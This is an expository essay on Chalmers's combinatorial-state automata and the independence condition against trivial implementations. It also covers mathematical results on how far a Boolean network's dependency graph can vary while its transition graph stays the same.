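In the last row, exchanging 0 and 1 in the first bit turns the ring into the other machine. Such exchanges never affect the dependency arrows, a fact that Picard Marchetto and Richard use in one of their proofs, and reordering the components only relabels the graph's nodes. Two machines with the same update rules therefore have the same dependency graph. They also have the same transition graph, because we can combine the one-to-one maps for the components into a whole-state isomorphism. But machines that match on one of these graphs may not match on the other.

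Chalmers's definition requires a device to have the same update rules as the CSA at the level of the CSA's substates. A device with the right connections but an "xor" where the table has an "and" does not implement the CSA. The definition leaves open how a part carries out its update function. In *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, Hanson and Walker (2020) place the CSA in the middle of three levels of description. The FSA is the level above, and in their example it counts to eight and starts over. The CSA assigns three bits to each of the eight states, which fixes the Boolean function for each bit and so the dependencies among the bits. The logic gates that compute these functions are the level below. An engineer can use "and", "or" and "not" gates or build everything from "nand" gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1, and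 the CSA is the same in both cases.

Hanson and Walker use the term "causal structure" only for the level of the gates. For Chalmers, the difference between the two circuits is one of grain. Treating each gate as a component would give a more detailed CSA for each circuit, and the two CSAs would differ.

### Causal topology

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers approaches the same idea from the physical side. He first defines causal topology informally, ignoring what the parts are made of and how the connections between them work. He compares it to the topology of a graph or network, except that it is dynamic. He then lists changes that preserve it. We can move or stretch the system, or replace a small part, such as a neuron, with a silicon chip that has the same local function. We can also replace the links between parts, for instance by using electrical instead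 of mechanical connections in a telephone exchange, provided that the dependencies stay the same.

Chalmers calls a property an "organizational invariant" if it survives every change that preserves causal topology. Most properties, such as flying, are not organizational invariants. An airplane can have the same causal topology on the ground as in the air. Digestion is another example. If we gradually replaced the parts of a digestive system with metal ones that interacted in the same way, eventually the system would no longer break down food. Chalmers argues that most mental properties, including conscious experiences, are organizational invariants.

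Later in the paper, he makes the notion of causal topology precise by identifying it with what a CSA describes, and he calls the CSA "a perfect formalization" of it. The parts of the system become the components, each part's relevant states become its substates, and the pattern of interaction becomes the set of update rules. The ring and the counter therefore differ in causal topology despite having the same transition graph, and so do machines A and B, which have the same arrows.

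The translation assumes that only a finite number of each part's states matter to the others. A neuron's voltage varies continuously, so the translation will lose some differences. Chalmers replies that the brain is noisy, and that its proper functioning is unlikely to depend on the tenth decimal place of any quantity. He adds that one could extend the formalism to continuous values if necessary.

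A system also has causal topology at several levels, depending on how finely we divide it. At a very coarse level, as Chalmers notes in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, the two hemispheres of a brain probably realize some simple organization with two components. Two brains could share that organization but little else. His claim about experience therefore applies only to a level fine enough to determine the system's behavioral dispositions, which in the brain is probably the level of neurons or something coarser. He also requires the two systems to be in corresponding states. Otherwise a person's sleeping twin might count as having the same organization without having the same experiences.

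## What makes a component separate

We write each total state of a CSA as a vector, but the vector is only notation. Sprevak makes this point by turning vectors into single numbers. If we use the entries as exponents of successive primes, the ring state (x, y) becomes 2ˣ × 3ʸ. The states 00, 10, 11 and 01 become 1, 2, 6 and 3, and the ring becomes an FSA that cycles through those numbers in that order. Every whole number has only one prime factorization, so we can always recover the two bits, and the two notations carry the same information. Any object that trivially implements the machine in one notation would trivially implement it in the other.

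The difference between a CSA and an FSA must therefore come from a condition on the physical system. Chalmers proposes an independence condition, which requires each entry of the vector to correspond to an independent element of the system. Sprevak considers this condition the most important part of the account because it is mainly what blocks Putnam's argument, but finds it frustratingly hard to spell out.

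### How a CSA collapses into an FSA

Chalmers shows what happens without the condition. Suppose a component's substates may be any groups of total physical states, provided that the groups for each component don't overlap and together cover every state. Now take any system that implements the FSA corresponding to a CSA. If T is the system's physical rule, F the automaton's rule and f the mapping between them, then for every physical state p

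f(T(p)) = F(f(p)).

Each FSA state corresponds to a vector, so we can define fᵢ(p) as the i-th entry of the vector for f(p). Reading off the i-th entry on both sides gives

fᵢ(T(p)) = Fᵢ(f₁(p), …, fₙ(p)) for every i.

This is almost the condition for implementing the CSA, except that each fᵢ depends on the whole physical state p instead of only on the state of part i. Under this looser condition, everything that implements the FSA also implements the CSA.

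If the groups of positions from which we read x and y can count as substates, a clock with one hand implements the ring as a CSA, although it has only one moving part. All the constructions that work for FSAs then also work for CSAs. A clock and a dial would implement every finite CSA without inputs, including the one that was supposed to describe the mind of someone who is blind, deaf and paralyzed.

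### Parity is not a part

The two-switch ring can be read as the counter in the same way. The counter's upper bit is the position of the second switch, and its lower bit is the parity of the two switches, which is 1 when they differ.

| First switch (ring's x) | Second switch (ring's y) | Counter's upper bit (y) | Counter's lower bit (x xor y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
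| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Requiring that the components be able to take their values in any combination does not exclude parity, because all four combinations of upper and lower bit appear in the table, and we can produce any of them by setting the switches. The problem is that the lower bit depends on both switches, including the second, which already holds the upper bit. Flipping the second switch therefore changes both of the counter's bits, and to change the upper bit alone we have to flip both switches.

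We could give parity its own physical location by wiring a lamp to the two switches so that it lights when they differ. The lamp still could not serve as the counter's lower bit. Suppose both switches are at 0 and someone lights the lamp with a separate battery. If the lamp were the lower bit, the counter would now be in state 01 and its next state should be 10, so the second switch should move to 1. Instead, the second switch copies the first and stays at 0. A component must affect the other parts as its update rules require, and the lamp has no effect on the switches.

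### Values that move around

Chalmers requires each component to have its own region. He calls this rule the easiest way to ensure independence, but concedes that it may exclude too much.

His example is virtual memory. An operating system may move a value from one memory location to another when it needs the space, and it records the current location in a pointer. The program keeps running as before. No fixed region of the machine holds a program component x throughout the run.

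Sprevak adds cases in which several components share a region at the same time. One wire can carry several signals at different frequencies, much as AM radio stations share the air. Some early computers stored bits as pulses traveling through a tube of mercury and identified each one by its arrival time. Engineers accept both as ways to keep values separate. Researchers who define components as directions in a neural network's activity also don't assume that each component has its own place.

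One of the two repairs Chalmers suggests is a more flexible independence condition, which he does not formulate. We might, for instance, let a component's region change, as long as no two components share a region at the same moment. A value in virtual memory would pass this test, but the counter's bits in the two-switch ring would fail it because both always depend on the second switch. The condition would need further loosening to admit the signals on a shared wire.

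Allowing regions to move also makes false matches easier to construct. Suppose the one-handed clock sits next to four switches that never change on their own, with A and C at 0 and B and D at 1. We say that A stores x when the hand is at 12 or 9 and B stores it otherwise, while C stores y when the hand is at 12 or 3 and D stores it otherwise. As the hand turns, the pair (x, y) goes through 00, 10, 11 and 01, just like the ring, and x and y never share a switch. The match fails only when someone intervenes. If we set A to 1 while the hand is at 12, the state becomes 10, so the ring's next state should be 11. But when the hand moves to 3, B and C give 10 again. A condition that allows moving regions must therefore be combined with a check on what happens after such interventions.

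The other repair is to show first that the computer implements a larger CSA under the strict rule, with one component for each memory cell and one for the pointer, and then that this larger CSA stands in an appropriate relation to the original one. For virtual memory, the relation is that x equals the value of the cell the pointer points to. Chalmers likes this approach because mathematicians could analyze the relation without worrying about physics or causation, but he admits that everything now depends on that relation.

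Both "the value of the cell named by the pointer" and "x xor y" are functions of several components. If the second stage permitted any such function, the two-switch ring would first implement the ring and then, through parity, the counter. The mathematical relation has to admit pointers and exclude parity, so it needs its own independence condition.

Each neuron in a brain occupies its own region, but in an ordinary computer simulation of that brain, the value for a given neuron may move from place to place in memory. Under the strict rule, the simulation might fail to implement the brain's CSA merely because of how the operating system manages memory, and hardly anyone would want the computer's mental life to depend on that.

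### Separate regions without interaction

The region rule may also be too permissive. Suppose we replace the one-handed clock with two identical clocks, side by side and set to the same time, and read x from the first and y from the second.

| Both hands at | x, from the first clock | y, from the second clock |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 |

Each bit now has its own region, and the pair goes through the ring's four states in order, but neither clock affects the other. We can show this by moving the first hand from 12 to 3 and leaving the second at 12. The state is now 10. In the ring, 10 is followed by 11, but here the hands move to 6 and 3, which again read as 10.

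Whether the two clocks implement the ring depends on which physical states we check. Every transition is correct while the hands agree, but the clocks fail if we include states in which they disagree. If we joined the hands with gears so that they could never disagree, the bits would have separate regions but could not vary separately. Chalmers can answer this, since he says his account depends on the requirement that the parts be "independently variable", but a rule requiring separate regions does not by itself guarantee that they are.

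Brown (2012) suggests in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation* that finite CSAs without inputs have trivial implementations very similar to the ones CSAs were introduced to avoid. An earlier version of this criticism, in Brown's *Implementation and indeterminacy* (2004), includes the complaint that CSAs are too loosely related to physical implementations. The pair of clocks shows how a trivial implementation could arise. We can extend the example to any finite CSA without inputs by giving every region its own clock and dial, with all the clocks set alike and all the dials set alike. Each dial position then corresponds to one possible starting state of the CSA. As with the two clocks, the device passes if we check only the states in which the regions agree, but usually fails if we reset one region alone.

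Sprevak reaches a similar conclusion for physical objects in general. We pick n neighboring regions of a rock. By Putnam's argument, each region implements any FSA we like. We can treat what happens at the border between two regions as an output of one and an input to the other, since a mapping alone is enough to turn physical events into inputs and outputs. The regions together then go through the state vectors of any CSA, with each region's state apparently depending on the others. Sprevak adds that the result is not hard to extend to what would have happened in other circumstances.

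As it stands, the construction matches the states that the regions actually go through, but heat flowing across a border does not ensure that a region would have responded as the table requires if its neighbor had been in a different state. The proof about dependency graphs showed that when a CSA without inputs has an arrow from one component to another, any system that passes the full test must have a corresponding physical influence. Parts that do not influence each other therefore cannot implement the ring. Sprevak is right that separate regions are not sufficient, but combining them with the full test excludes both the clocks and a rock that merely passes through the right sequence. It does not exclude a system in which every part responds to far too much.

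### Records that pass every test

The growing records of the three-component example, in which [a, b, c] with input I becomes [abcI, abcI, abcI], are a system of this kind. A version for the ring is easier to follow. We have two boxes, each containing a record, and at every step each box receives a copy of both records, so that [a, b] becomes [ab, ab]. The boxes are separate regions, and we can put any record in either box without touching the other. To read the records as states of the ring, we begin with records that are single bits and then apply these two rules:

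f₁(ab) = not f₂(b)

f₂(ab) = f₁(a)

In the first box, the record ab stands for the opposite of what b stood for in the second box. In the second box, ab stands for what a stood for in the first. These are the ring's update rules, so the transitions are correct for every combination of records. But the boxes only copy records, and y is negated only in the mapping.

Chalmers argues that the components of any such implementation need more possible states at every step. If each of n components has k possible values at one step, then each must be able to register all kⁿ combinations of those values at the next step, and k to the power n² at the step after that. In the two-box version, a box needs 2 possible states, then 4, 16 and 256. A real ring avoids this growth because its switches store no history. Once the first switch has moved to the opposite of the second, it keeps no record of how it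 got there, so two positions are enough for as long as the machine runs.

This growth rules out brain-sized versions, but small machines can still work this way for short runs. After four steps of the two-box ring, the records are only 16 times as long as at the start, and anyone could carry out those steps with pencil and paper. Chalmers's conclusion that no realistic system could work this way therefore holds only for automata complex enough to be candidates for minds and for runs of more than a few steps.

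Even giant systems that we can only imagine trouble Chalmers, and how much they matter depends on how computation and mind are related. If implementing the right CSA produces a mind only as a law of nature, we can ignore systems that the laws of nature probably rule out. If it does so as a matter of logic, a universe large enough to hold the records would contain a mind. Chalmers considers accepting this, because perhaps a system that large really does contain every computation, just as Borges's imaginary library contains every possible book. In the end he prefers to exclude these systems.

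Chalmers requires a uniform causal mechanism because he wants to exclude the highly disjunctive mechanism he sees in the false cases. But the two boxes do exactly the same thing at every step. The disjunctive part is the set of records that count as a 1. A clause that excluded such sets would have to specify which groupings of physical states are acceptable, and Chalmers declined to do that in his reply to Putnam.

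The clause about causal relevance doesn't solve the problem either. In one sense the records are already relevant, since each affects all the later ones. If relevance instead means affecting the system's outputs, the clause can't be applied to a CSA that has no outputs.

The growing records illustrate a general feature of mappings that send many physical states to one formal state. *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?* (Scheutz, 2001) proposes a definition of implementation based on bisimilarity. Two systems are bisimilar if we can pair their states so that, from any paired states, whenever either system takes a step, the other can take a step to a matching state. One state may have many partners, so the boxes and the ring are bisimilar without being isomorphic. Scheutz's definition does not distinguish bisimilar systems that are isomorphic from those that are not, so a system's causal complexity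 can differ from the complexity of its computation. Scheutz thinks this does not harm computationalism, the view that thinking is a form of computation. The consequences for functionalism are less clear, because the boxes have the ring's computational organization and a great deal of causal organization that the ring lacks.

Some philosophers would rather replace the mapping account than repair it. Scheutz (1999) argues in *When Physical Systems Realize Functions* that no account which matches physical states to computational states can overcome Putnam's theorem under the standard notions of computation. Scheutz instead proposes the notion of realizing a function, developed from physical theories. Sprevak would keep the independence condition but explain it by what the physical features represent. On this view, two frequencies on one wire could be separate components because they represent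 different things. This requires an account of representation, which Chalmers finds too obscure for this purpose, and which could bring minds into the explanation of computation. If being a separate component depended on how people treat the system, using computation to explain minds would be circular.

### What goes on inside a component

The independence condition concerns the boundaries between components, not their contents. Brown objects that a CSA can perform any computation in a single step, because an update function may be any function of the total state. For example, one component's rule could be to become 1 if the other components hold a prime number and 0 otherwise. The prime test is then a single transition in the CSA, but the corresponding part of a physical system would need some mechanism for doing the test, and the CSA would not describe that mechanism.

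If the vector is infinite, the rule could even require the component to become 1 exactly when the others encode a program that eventually stops. Turing proved that no program can decide in every case whether another program will stop. Brown notes that unrestricted CSAs can in this way "compute" the uncomputable, and concludes that the CSA is not a computational model in the usual sense. It also does not show algorithms clearly, since a reader cannot tell from a table of transitions which method the machine is using.

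Sprevak has a related worry that the CSA version of a Turing machine represents the head and the squares of the tape with entries that all look alike. Computer scientists distinguish the head, which controls the calculation, from the tape, which stores the data, and expect different kinds of physical parts to play the two roles. A Turing machine's head also has to pass through every intervening square to get from square 1 to square 15,000, whereas a CSA's update function can consult any entry directly. We could add labels for control and data to the CSA, but quantum computers, register machines and models in cognitive science would each need different labels.

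These objections count against Chalmers's claim that a theory of implementation for CSAs provides one for every kind of computation. They count less against the CSA as a description of causal organization. We can divide a component further if its hidden mechanism matters, and a label such as "data" adds nothing if only the pattern of interaction matters. The definition doesn't specify how small the components should be, so one system could contain an entire computer where another has a lookup table, and both would implement the same CSA if we treated each device as a single component.

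### Two automata in the same parts

Even with the boundaries fixed, a component's values can be grouped in more than one way. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir argues that theories of implementation that block Putnam's conclusion still allow a system to implement different complex automata at the same time. Shagrir claims that such systems are possible under the actual laws of nature, so we cannot dismiss them for their size, as we can the giant records.

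A device with two parts can implement both the ring and the counter as CSAs. Each part has four voltage levels. We read a ring bit from each part by asking whether its voltage is at least 2, and a counter bit by asking whether its voltage is odd. If the engineer wires the parts so that both sets of bits follow their own rules, a run from 0 volts looks like this:

| First part | Second part | Ring state | Counter state |
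|---|---|---|---|
| 0 volts | 0 volts | 00 | 00 |
| 2 volts | 1 volt | 10 | 01 |
| 3 volts | 2 volts | 11 | 10 |
| 1 volt | 3 volts | 01 | 11 |

The rules hold for all 16 combinations of voltages, including the 12 that this run never reaches. Both readings take each bit from a single part, unlike the parity reading.

A natural reply is that the device contains two machines in one box. Chalmers accepts such cases. If a future computer ran two complex AI programs, each sufficient for a mind, he would expect two minds. He therefore suggests assigning mental properties to a pair of system and CSA, not to the system alone. He says much the same about Searle's Chinese room, in which a person follows written instructions for manipulating symbols. The person's brain supports one causal organization, and the marks on paper support another.

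The reply is less convincing when we cannot separate the device into one machine for each automaton. Suppose a device has two parts, each with three levels: low, medium and high. At every step, the second part copies the first. The first part stays high if it is high, goes to low if both parts are low, and goes to medium in all other cases. Let x and y be the bits we assign to the first and second parts. If we count medium and high as 1, the device follows the rule (x or y, x). If we count only high as 1, it follows the rule (x, x). Only in the first automaton does y affect x. We cannot separate the device into two machines because three levels are too few to hold two independent bits.

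In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue that people usually conflate two phenomena when they say it is indeterminate what a system computes. Calling a high voltage 0 instead of 1 changes only the label, but grouping medium voltage with low instead of high can change which components depend on which.

Shagrir has argued elsewhere that simultaneous implementation challenges the thesis that the right computation is sufficient for a mind. If a brain implemented a second automaton that was also sufficient for a mind, Chalmers would have to accept a second mind in the same neurons. The possibility of such systems does not show that any brain is one of them, and the demands on a second grouping increase rapidly with the number of components. But the three-level device is enough to raise a problem for comparing two systems part by part,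 because it matches each of two automata that do not match each other. Both groupings give every component two values, so the only way to avoid choosing between them is to ask for a finer description with more than two values per component.

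## How much the dependency graph can vary while the transitions stay the same

Suppose we have fixed a machine's components and the values they can take. How much could we then infer about its dependencies from the shape of its transition graph alone?

A count suggests that the whole-state transitions may determine very little about how the components depend on each other. Only 48 of the 40,320 one-to-one relabelings of a three-bit machine's total states are component-wise. Different relabelings can produce the same machine, so the machines also need counting. There are 7! = 5,040 three-bit machines that run through all eight states in a single cycle. Component-wise renaming can turn any one of them into at most 48 versions, including itself. The 5,040 machines therefore fall into at least 105 groups, and machines in different groups differ in more than the names of their components and values.

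Two states are neighbors if they differ in exactly one bit. The dependency graph has an arrow from j to i when two neighbors that differ in bit j have successors that differ in bit i. Bridoux, Picard Marchetto and Richard (2024), in *Asynchronous dynamics of isomorphic Boolean networks*, use the known fact that the relabelings that keep all neighbors together are exactly the component-wise ones. Every other relabeling separates some neighbors and makes neighbors of some states that weren't neighbors before, so the arrows then depend on comparing a different set of pairs of states.

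### From one arrow to all of them

Two bits are enough for an extreme example:

J(x, y) = (0, x)

K(x, y) = (x xor y, x xor y)

| State in J | Next state in J | Partner in K | Next state in K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 01 | 01 | 11 |
| 11 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
| 01 | 00 | 11 | 00 |
| 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |

In both machines, two states lead to a third, which leads to a fixed point. But J has only one arrow, from x to y, while K has all four possible arrows. The example extends to any even number of bits. In the larger version of J, the second bit copies the first and all the others become 0. In the larger version of K, every bit becomes 1 if the number of 1s in the current state is odd, and 0 otherwise. With 100 bits, J still has one arrow and K has 10,000.

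Picard Marchetto and Richard prove that this extends beyond one family. Every machine with five or more bits, except the identity (which leaves every state as it is) and the constants (which send every state to the same one), is isomorphic to a machine in which every component depends on every component, including itself. The two exceptions are unavoidable because, however we relabel the states, each bit of the identity still depends only on itself and a constant still has no dependencies.

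The proof relies on labeling three consecutive states, a → b → c, so that the labels of a and b differ only in bit i and the labels of b and c differ in every bit. Since b and c are the successors of a and b, flipping bit i in a's label changes the next value of every component, which gives the graph arrows from i to all of them. If we can do this once for each bit, using different states each time, we obtain all n² arrows.

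Picard Marchetto and Richard gave these labels for four bits in a 2021 presentation:

| Bit that differs between a and b | Label of a | Label of b | Label of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1100 | 0100 | 1011 |
| 2 | 0110 | 0010 | 1101 |
| 3 | 0011 | 0001 | 1110 |
| 4 | 1001 | 1000 | 0111 |

The 12 labels are all different, and we can give the other four labels to the remaining states in any order. The method works for any four-bit machine that has four separate paths of three states. A four-bit binary counter's cycle of 16 states contains four such paths. The counter's dependency graph has only 10 arrows, because each bit depends on itself and the lower bits, but a relabeled version has all 16 possible arrows.

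Some machines do not have enough separate paths, so the full proof uses two more constructions. One applies to machines with at least 2n fixed points. It surrounds a state that is not fixed with neighbors that are, so that flipping a bit makes a large difference to what happens next. The other applies to machines with a group of at least 2n states, none of which leads to any state in the group.

Every machine with five or more bits meets at least one of the conditions. Suppose a five-bit machine has fewer than 10 fixed points and fewer than 5 cycles of three or more states. If we remove all the fixed points and one state from each of the longer cycles, we remove at most 13 of the 32 states, so at least 19 remain. The only cycles left have two states, so we can divide the remaining states into two groups with no transitions within either group. The larger group has at least 10 states, and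 none of them leads to another member.

For smaller machines, Picard Marchetto and Richard confirmed by computer that the result holds for three bits, but they did not settle the case of four. For two bits it fails for six transition graphs, including the single cycle that the ring and the counter share.

In the opposite direction, they also prove that with five or more bits, no transition graph forces every component to depend on every other, because some relabeling always removes at least one arrow. Suppose bit i does not depend on another bit, j. Then the states that lead to i = 0 come in pairs that differ only in j, so there is an even number of them. The same is true of those among them in which i is already 0. Conversely, suppose a set contains half of all the states, an even number of states lead into it, and an even number of those are already in it. Then we can label the states so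 that i is 0 exactly in that set and does not depend on j. To find such a set, we start with all the states and remove two at a time, keeping both numbers even, until half are left.

Together, the two results imply that with five or more bits, the dependency graph can be deduced from the transition graph only for the identity and the constants. With two bits, there is one further exception. The machine (not x, y) swaps 00 with 10 and 01 with 11. The only other machines isomorphic to it are (x, not y) and (not x, not y), and in all three, each bit depends only on itself.

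### How sparse or dense the graph can be

Some relabeling always removes an arrow, but it may not be possible to remove many. Picard Marchetto and Richard construct n-bit machines for which every isomorphic machine has at least n²/9 arrows. They choose a set A of about 2^(n/4) states, send all of them to one member of A, and leave every other state fixed. With 100 bits, A has about 34 million states, a tiny fraction of the total, and every isomorphic machine has at least 1,112 of the 10,000 possible arrows.

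This is because, however we label the states, a small set cannot contain most of its members' neighbors. If its members have on average d neighbors in the set, the set must have at least 2ᵈ states. Given the size of A, d is at most about n/4, so at least about three quarters of single-bit changes to states in A lead out of A. The state in A goes to z and its neighbor outside A stays where it is, so flipping that bit affects every component in which the neighbor differs from z. The rest of the proof deals with labelings that place A close to z, where such a flip would affect few components.

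Bridoux, Perrot and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction graphs of isomorphic automata networks I*, extend this work to components with more than two values. If each component has three or more values, the result about complete dependency graphs holds for any number of components. They also raise the lower bound for the densest cases to n²/4 arrows, rounded down, which is 2,500 for 100 components. Finally, they prove that we can always relabel the states so that at least one component has few inputs. The limit on that component's inputs depends on the number of values per component, but not on the number of components.

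At the other extreme, some machines have transitions that are compatible with almost any dependencies. In their paper on universal dynamics, Bridoux and colleagues call a machine universal if every dependency graph with at least one arrow belongs to some machine isomorphic to it. Three components allow 511 such graphs, and a universal three-component machine has an isomorphic version for each.

Universal machines exist, but none can be built from bits. Every universal machine reaches a single fixed point within two steps, because one of the graphs it must be compatible with allows nothing slower. In another of those graphs, each component depends only on itself. A bit that depends only on itself must copy or reverse its value, so two different states of a machine built from bits never lead to the same state, and the machine cannot reach a single fixed point from all of them. A component with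 three values can depend only on itself and still lose information, for instance if 2 goes to 1 while 1 and 0 both go to 0.

Even three values are not enough for universality when there are several components. Suppose only one component depends on anything, and it depends on itself. The others are constant, so the machine can reach at most q states in one step, where q is the number of values per component. If instead each of the n components depends on itself, each has at least two possible next values, and the machine can reach at least 2ⁿ states in one step. Isomorphic machines have the same number of reachable states, so q must be at least 2ⁿ. The full proof raises the minimum to 3ⁿ and shows that 3ⁿ is enough, which is nine values per component for two components and 59,049 for ten.

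Bridoux and colleagues consider such large components contrary to the spirit of automata networks, in which complexity comes from the number of simple parts and the connections between them. But near-universal machines exist with only three values per component. For any n, at least one transition graph is compatible with every dependency graph that has a cycle passing through all n components, and almost all large graphs have such a cycle.

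Less is known about bits. For large n, the most flexible n-bit transition graph is compatible with at least about 2^((n−1)²) of the 2^(n²) possible dependency graphs. This lower bound is a vanishing share of the total as n grows, and nobody has shown whether the true share approaches 1. We can get any dependency pattern we want among some of the bits if we let the others be connected in any way. For example, there is a 12-bit transition graph such that, for any pattern of arrows among eight components, an isomorphic machine has exactly that pattern among eight of its bits.

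### What cycles in the transitions require

François Robert proved the most basic limit on this freedom in 1980. If the dependency graph has no cycles, and no component depends on itself, then the machine reaches the same fixed point from every starting state in at most n steps. This is because components that depend on nothing are constant after one step, components that depend only on those are constant after two steps, and so on through the graph.

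Any machine that keeps cycling among several states, or that has more than one fixed point, must therefore have a cycle of dependencies or a component that depends on itself, however its states are relabeled. The counter has self-dependence rather than a cycle, because its lower bit affects its upper bit but not the reverse. A two-bit machine that counts down from 3 and stops at 0 always ends at the same fixed point, but it needs three steps to get there from 11. Every machine isomorphic to it must therefore also have a cycle or a self-dependence.

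The converse of Robert's theorem is false, because a machine can have feedback and still always settle quickly. Machine K, for example, settles at 00 within two steps from any state, although each of its bits depends on both bits.

*Period Piece* (Bridoux, Gadouleau and colleagues, 2026) describes Robert's theorem as the seminal result in the field and reviews several results that build on it. One is that if deleting τ components eliminates all cycles and self-dependences, the machine has at most 2^τ fixed points, because the values of those components at a fixed point determine all the others. Eliminating the cycles and self-dependences of a machine with 1,000 fixed points therefore requires deleting at least ten components, whatever labels we use.

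If a Boolean machine's dependency graph is a single cycle, the machine has either no fixed points or two. The ring has none, and the machine that swaps its bits has two. If the graph is not a single cycle but its arrows still lead from every component to every other, directly or through intermediate components, some machine with that graph has exactly one fixed point.

A dependency graph rules out some transition graphs, but in general it is hard to work out which ones. *Period Piece* proves that deciding whether a given dependency graph allows a Boolean machine with exactly one fixed point is NEXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the size of the graph. Some related questions are easy. For example, every graph with a cycle or a self-dependence allows a machine with no fixed points and another with at least two.

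### Machines whose components have few inputs

The limit is stricter if each component may depend on only a few others. Aracena and colleagues first count the transition graphs of reversible machines, in which every state has exactly one predecessor. Each graph consists entirely of cycles, so the cycle lengths fully describe it. There are as many of these graphs as ways to write 2ⁿ as a sum of positive whole numbers, disregarding order. For two bits there are five: 4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1.

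With 20 bits there are more than 10¹¹³³ reversible transition graphs. If each of the 20 components may have at most three inputs, we can choose three inputs for each component in 1,140 ways and a rule for combining them in 256 ways, so there are fewer than 10¹¹⁰ such machines. Hardly any of the reversible transition graphs can therefore belong to one of these machines. The gap widens as n grows, because the number of transition graphs grows doubly exponentially.

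We can identify some of the excluded graphs with other arguments, though not with the counting argument. Suppose a component changes its value in some state, and its rule uses d bits, including its own. It must make the same change in all 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ states that share those d bits. If its rule does not use its own value, it changes in half of all states. Any machine other than the identity must therefore change many states if each component has few inputs. With 20 bits and three inputs per component, it must change at least 131,072 states. A machine that exchanges two states and fixes the rest needs a component with at least n − 1 inputs.

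Zapata-Cortés and Aracena (2025) prove in *Hamiltonian dynamics of Boolean networks* that a machine in which exactly one state has no predecessor needs even more dependencies. Exactly one other state must have two predecessors, and these two states differ in some bit j. If every state had exactly one predecessor, j would become 1 from half of all states, an even number. Here the number is one more or one less, so it is odd. But if j did not depend on some bit i, the states that lead to j = 1 would come in pairs that differ only in i, so their number would be even. So j depends on all n bits. In the machine that counts down from 3 and stops at 0, the state without a predecessor is 11 and the state with two is 00. They differ in both bits, so each bit depends on both bits and the dependency graph has all four arrows.

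Long cycles, by contrast, may need very few inputs. Aracena and colleagues give a three-bit machine with the rule

(x, y, z) → (z, x xor z, y).

The state 000 is a fixed point, and the other seven states form a cycle:

100 → 010 → 001 → 110 → 011 → 111 → 101 → 100.

The machine has only four arrows, and no component has more than two inputs. The construction treats the states as elements of a finite field, a number system with finitely many members, and multiplies by a suitable element at each step. It works for two or more bits. With 20 bits, it gives a cycle of 1,048,575 states, and each component still has at most two inputs.

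We can include 000 in the cycle as well by changing two of the eight transitions, so that 101 leads to 000 and 000 leads to 100. The rules for y and z stay the same, but the new value of x is now the opposite of z when y is 0 and x equals z, and z otherwise. So x depends on all three bits, and the dependency graph has six arrows instead of four. If we do the same with n bits, one component depends on all n.

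### The single cycle through all states

Aracena and colleagues discuss the open question of whether a fixed number of inputs per component is enough to produce a single cycle through all 2ⁿ states, however large n is. Aracena and Zapata conjecture that it is not, and that the largest number of inputs to any component must grow at least in proportion to n.

A machine with n bits, where n is at least three, cannot cycle through all 2ⁿ states if each bit has at most two inputs. Such a cycle is reversible, so each bit must become 1 from exactly half of all states. The only rules with at most two inputs that meet this condition are copying a bit, flipping a bit, and taking the XOR of two bits or its opposite. With four or more bits, any machine built from these rules that returns to its starting state after 2ⁿ steps has already returned after half as many, so it misses some states. For three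 bits, a computer search found no machine that visits every state with at most two inputs per bit.

The conjecture also holds for machines in which deleting one component would remove all cycles and self-dependences from the dependency graph. These include shift registers, in which every bit except one copies the next. With three or more bits, such a machine can cycle through all its states only if some component depends on all n components.

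A weaker bound applies to Gray codes, machines that run through all their states in one cycle and change exactly one bit at each step, as the ring does. Over a full cycle, the n components change 2ⁿ times in total, or 2ⁿ/n times each on average. But a component with d inputs must change in at least 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ states. Aracena and colleagues combine these facts to show that the average number of inputs per component is at least log₂ n. A 1,024-bit Gray code therefore needs at least ten inputs per component on average. The bound applies only to machines that are Gray codes themselves, since a relabeled version may change several bits at once.

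The result about shift registers led them to suggest that every reversible machine in which no component has all n inputs might have an even number of cycles, which would rule out a single cycle. Zapata-Cortés and Aracena report a counterexample found by Florian Bridoux, a five-bit machine that runs through all 32 states in one cycle even though none of its components has more than four inputs. The example does not refute the original conjecture, since four inputs out of five is still a large proportion.

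The problem appears to be unsolved. Aracena and colleagues still list it as open in the version published in *Natural Computing* in 2026. *Period Piece*, from October 2026, cites their work without reporting a solution, and no proof or counterexample seems to have appeared since.

Zapata-Cortés and Aracena prove that a machine with a single cycle through all its states cannot consist of two groups of components with no arrows between them. If it did, a group of k bits would have to cycle through all 2ᵏ of its own states. Since both cycle lengths would be powers of two, the whole machine would repeat as soon as the larger group did, before reaching all 2ⁿ states. They also show that for any two components in such a machine, at least one must affect the other, directly or through other components. The influence may run in only one direction, as in the counter.

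### Updating one component at a time

All these results assume that every component updates simultaneously. Biologists who model gene networks often let only one component update at a time, in no fixed order. The resulting diagram has an arrow from one state to another when they differ in a single bit and the update rule would flip that bit. The ring has only one possible move from any state, but the counter has two from 01 and from 11, because its rule would flip both bits there.

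The ordinary transition graph leaves this asynchronous diagram largely undetermined. Bridoux and colleagues study the diagram's attractors, which are groups of states that the machine cannot leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. If a machine has fixed points, some isomorphic machine has only its fixed points as attractors. Yet almost every large machine is also isomorphic to one with at least 0.046 × 2ⁿ attractors, each with at most four states.

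Conversely, if two machines have one-at-a-time diagrams of the same shape, their ordinary transition graphs almost always have the same shape too. For a machine chosen at random, the probability that this holds approaches 1 as the number of bits grows. Bridoux and colleagues prove this by showing that a one-to-one mapping between two such diagrams almost always maps neighboring states to neighboring states. The mapping is then component-wise, so the two machines also have the same dependency graph.

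## Testing a component match by intervening on single components

An undisturbed run may not show whether a system's parts correspond to an automaton's components. For example, two clocks that never affect each other can go through the ring's four states in order. To find out, we have to change one part and see what follows. Researchers in causal modelling have used such interventions to define when a detailed model and a simpler one share a causal structure.

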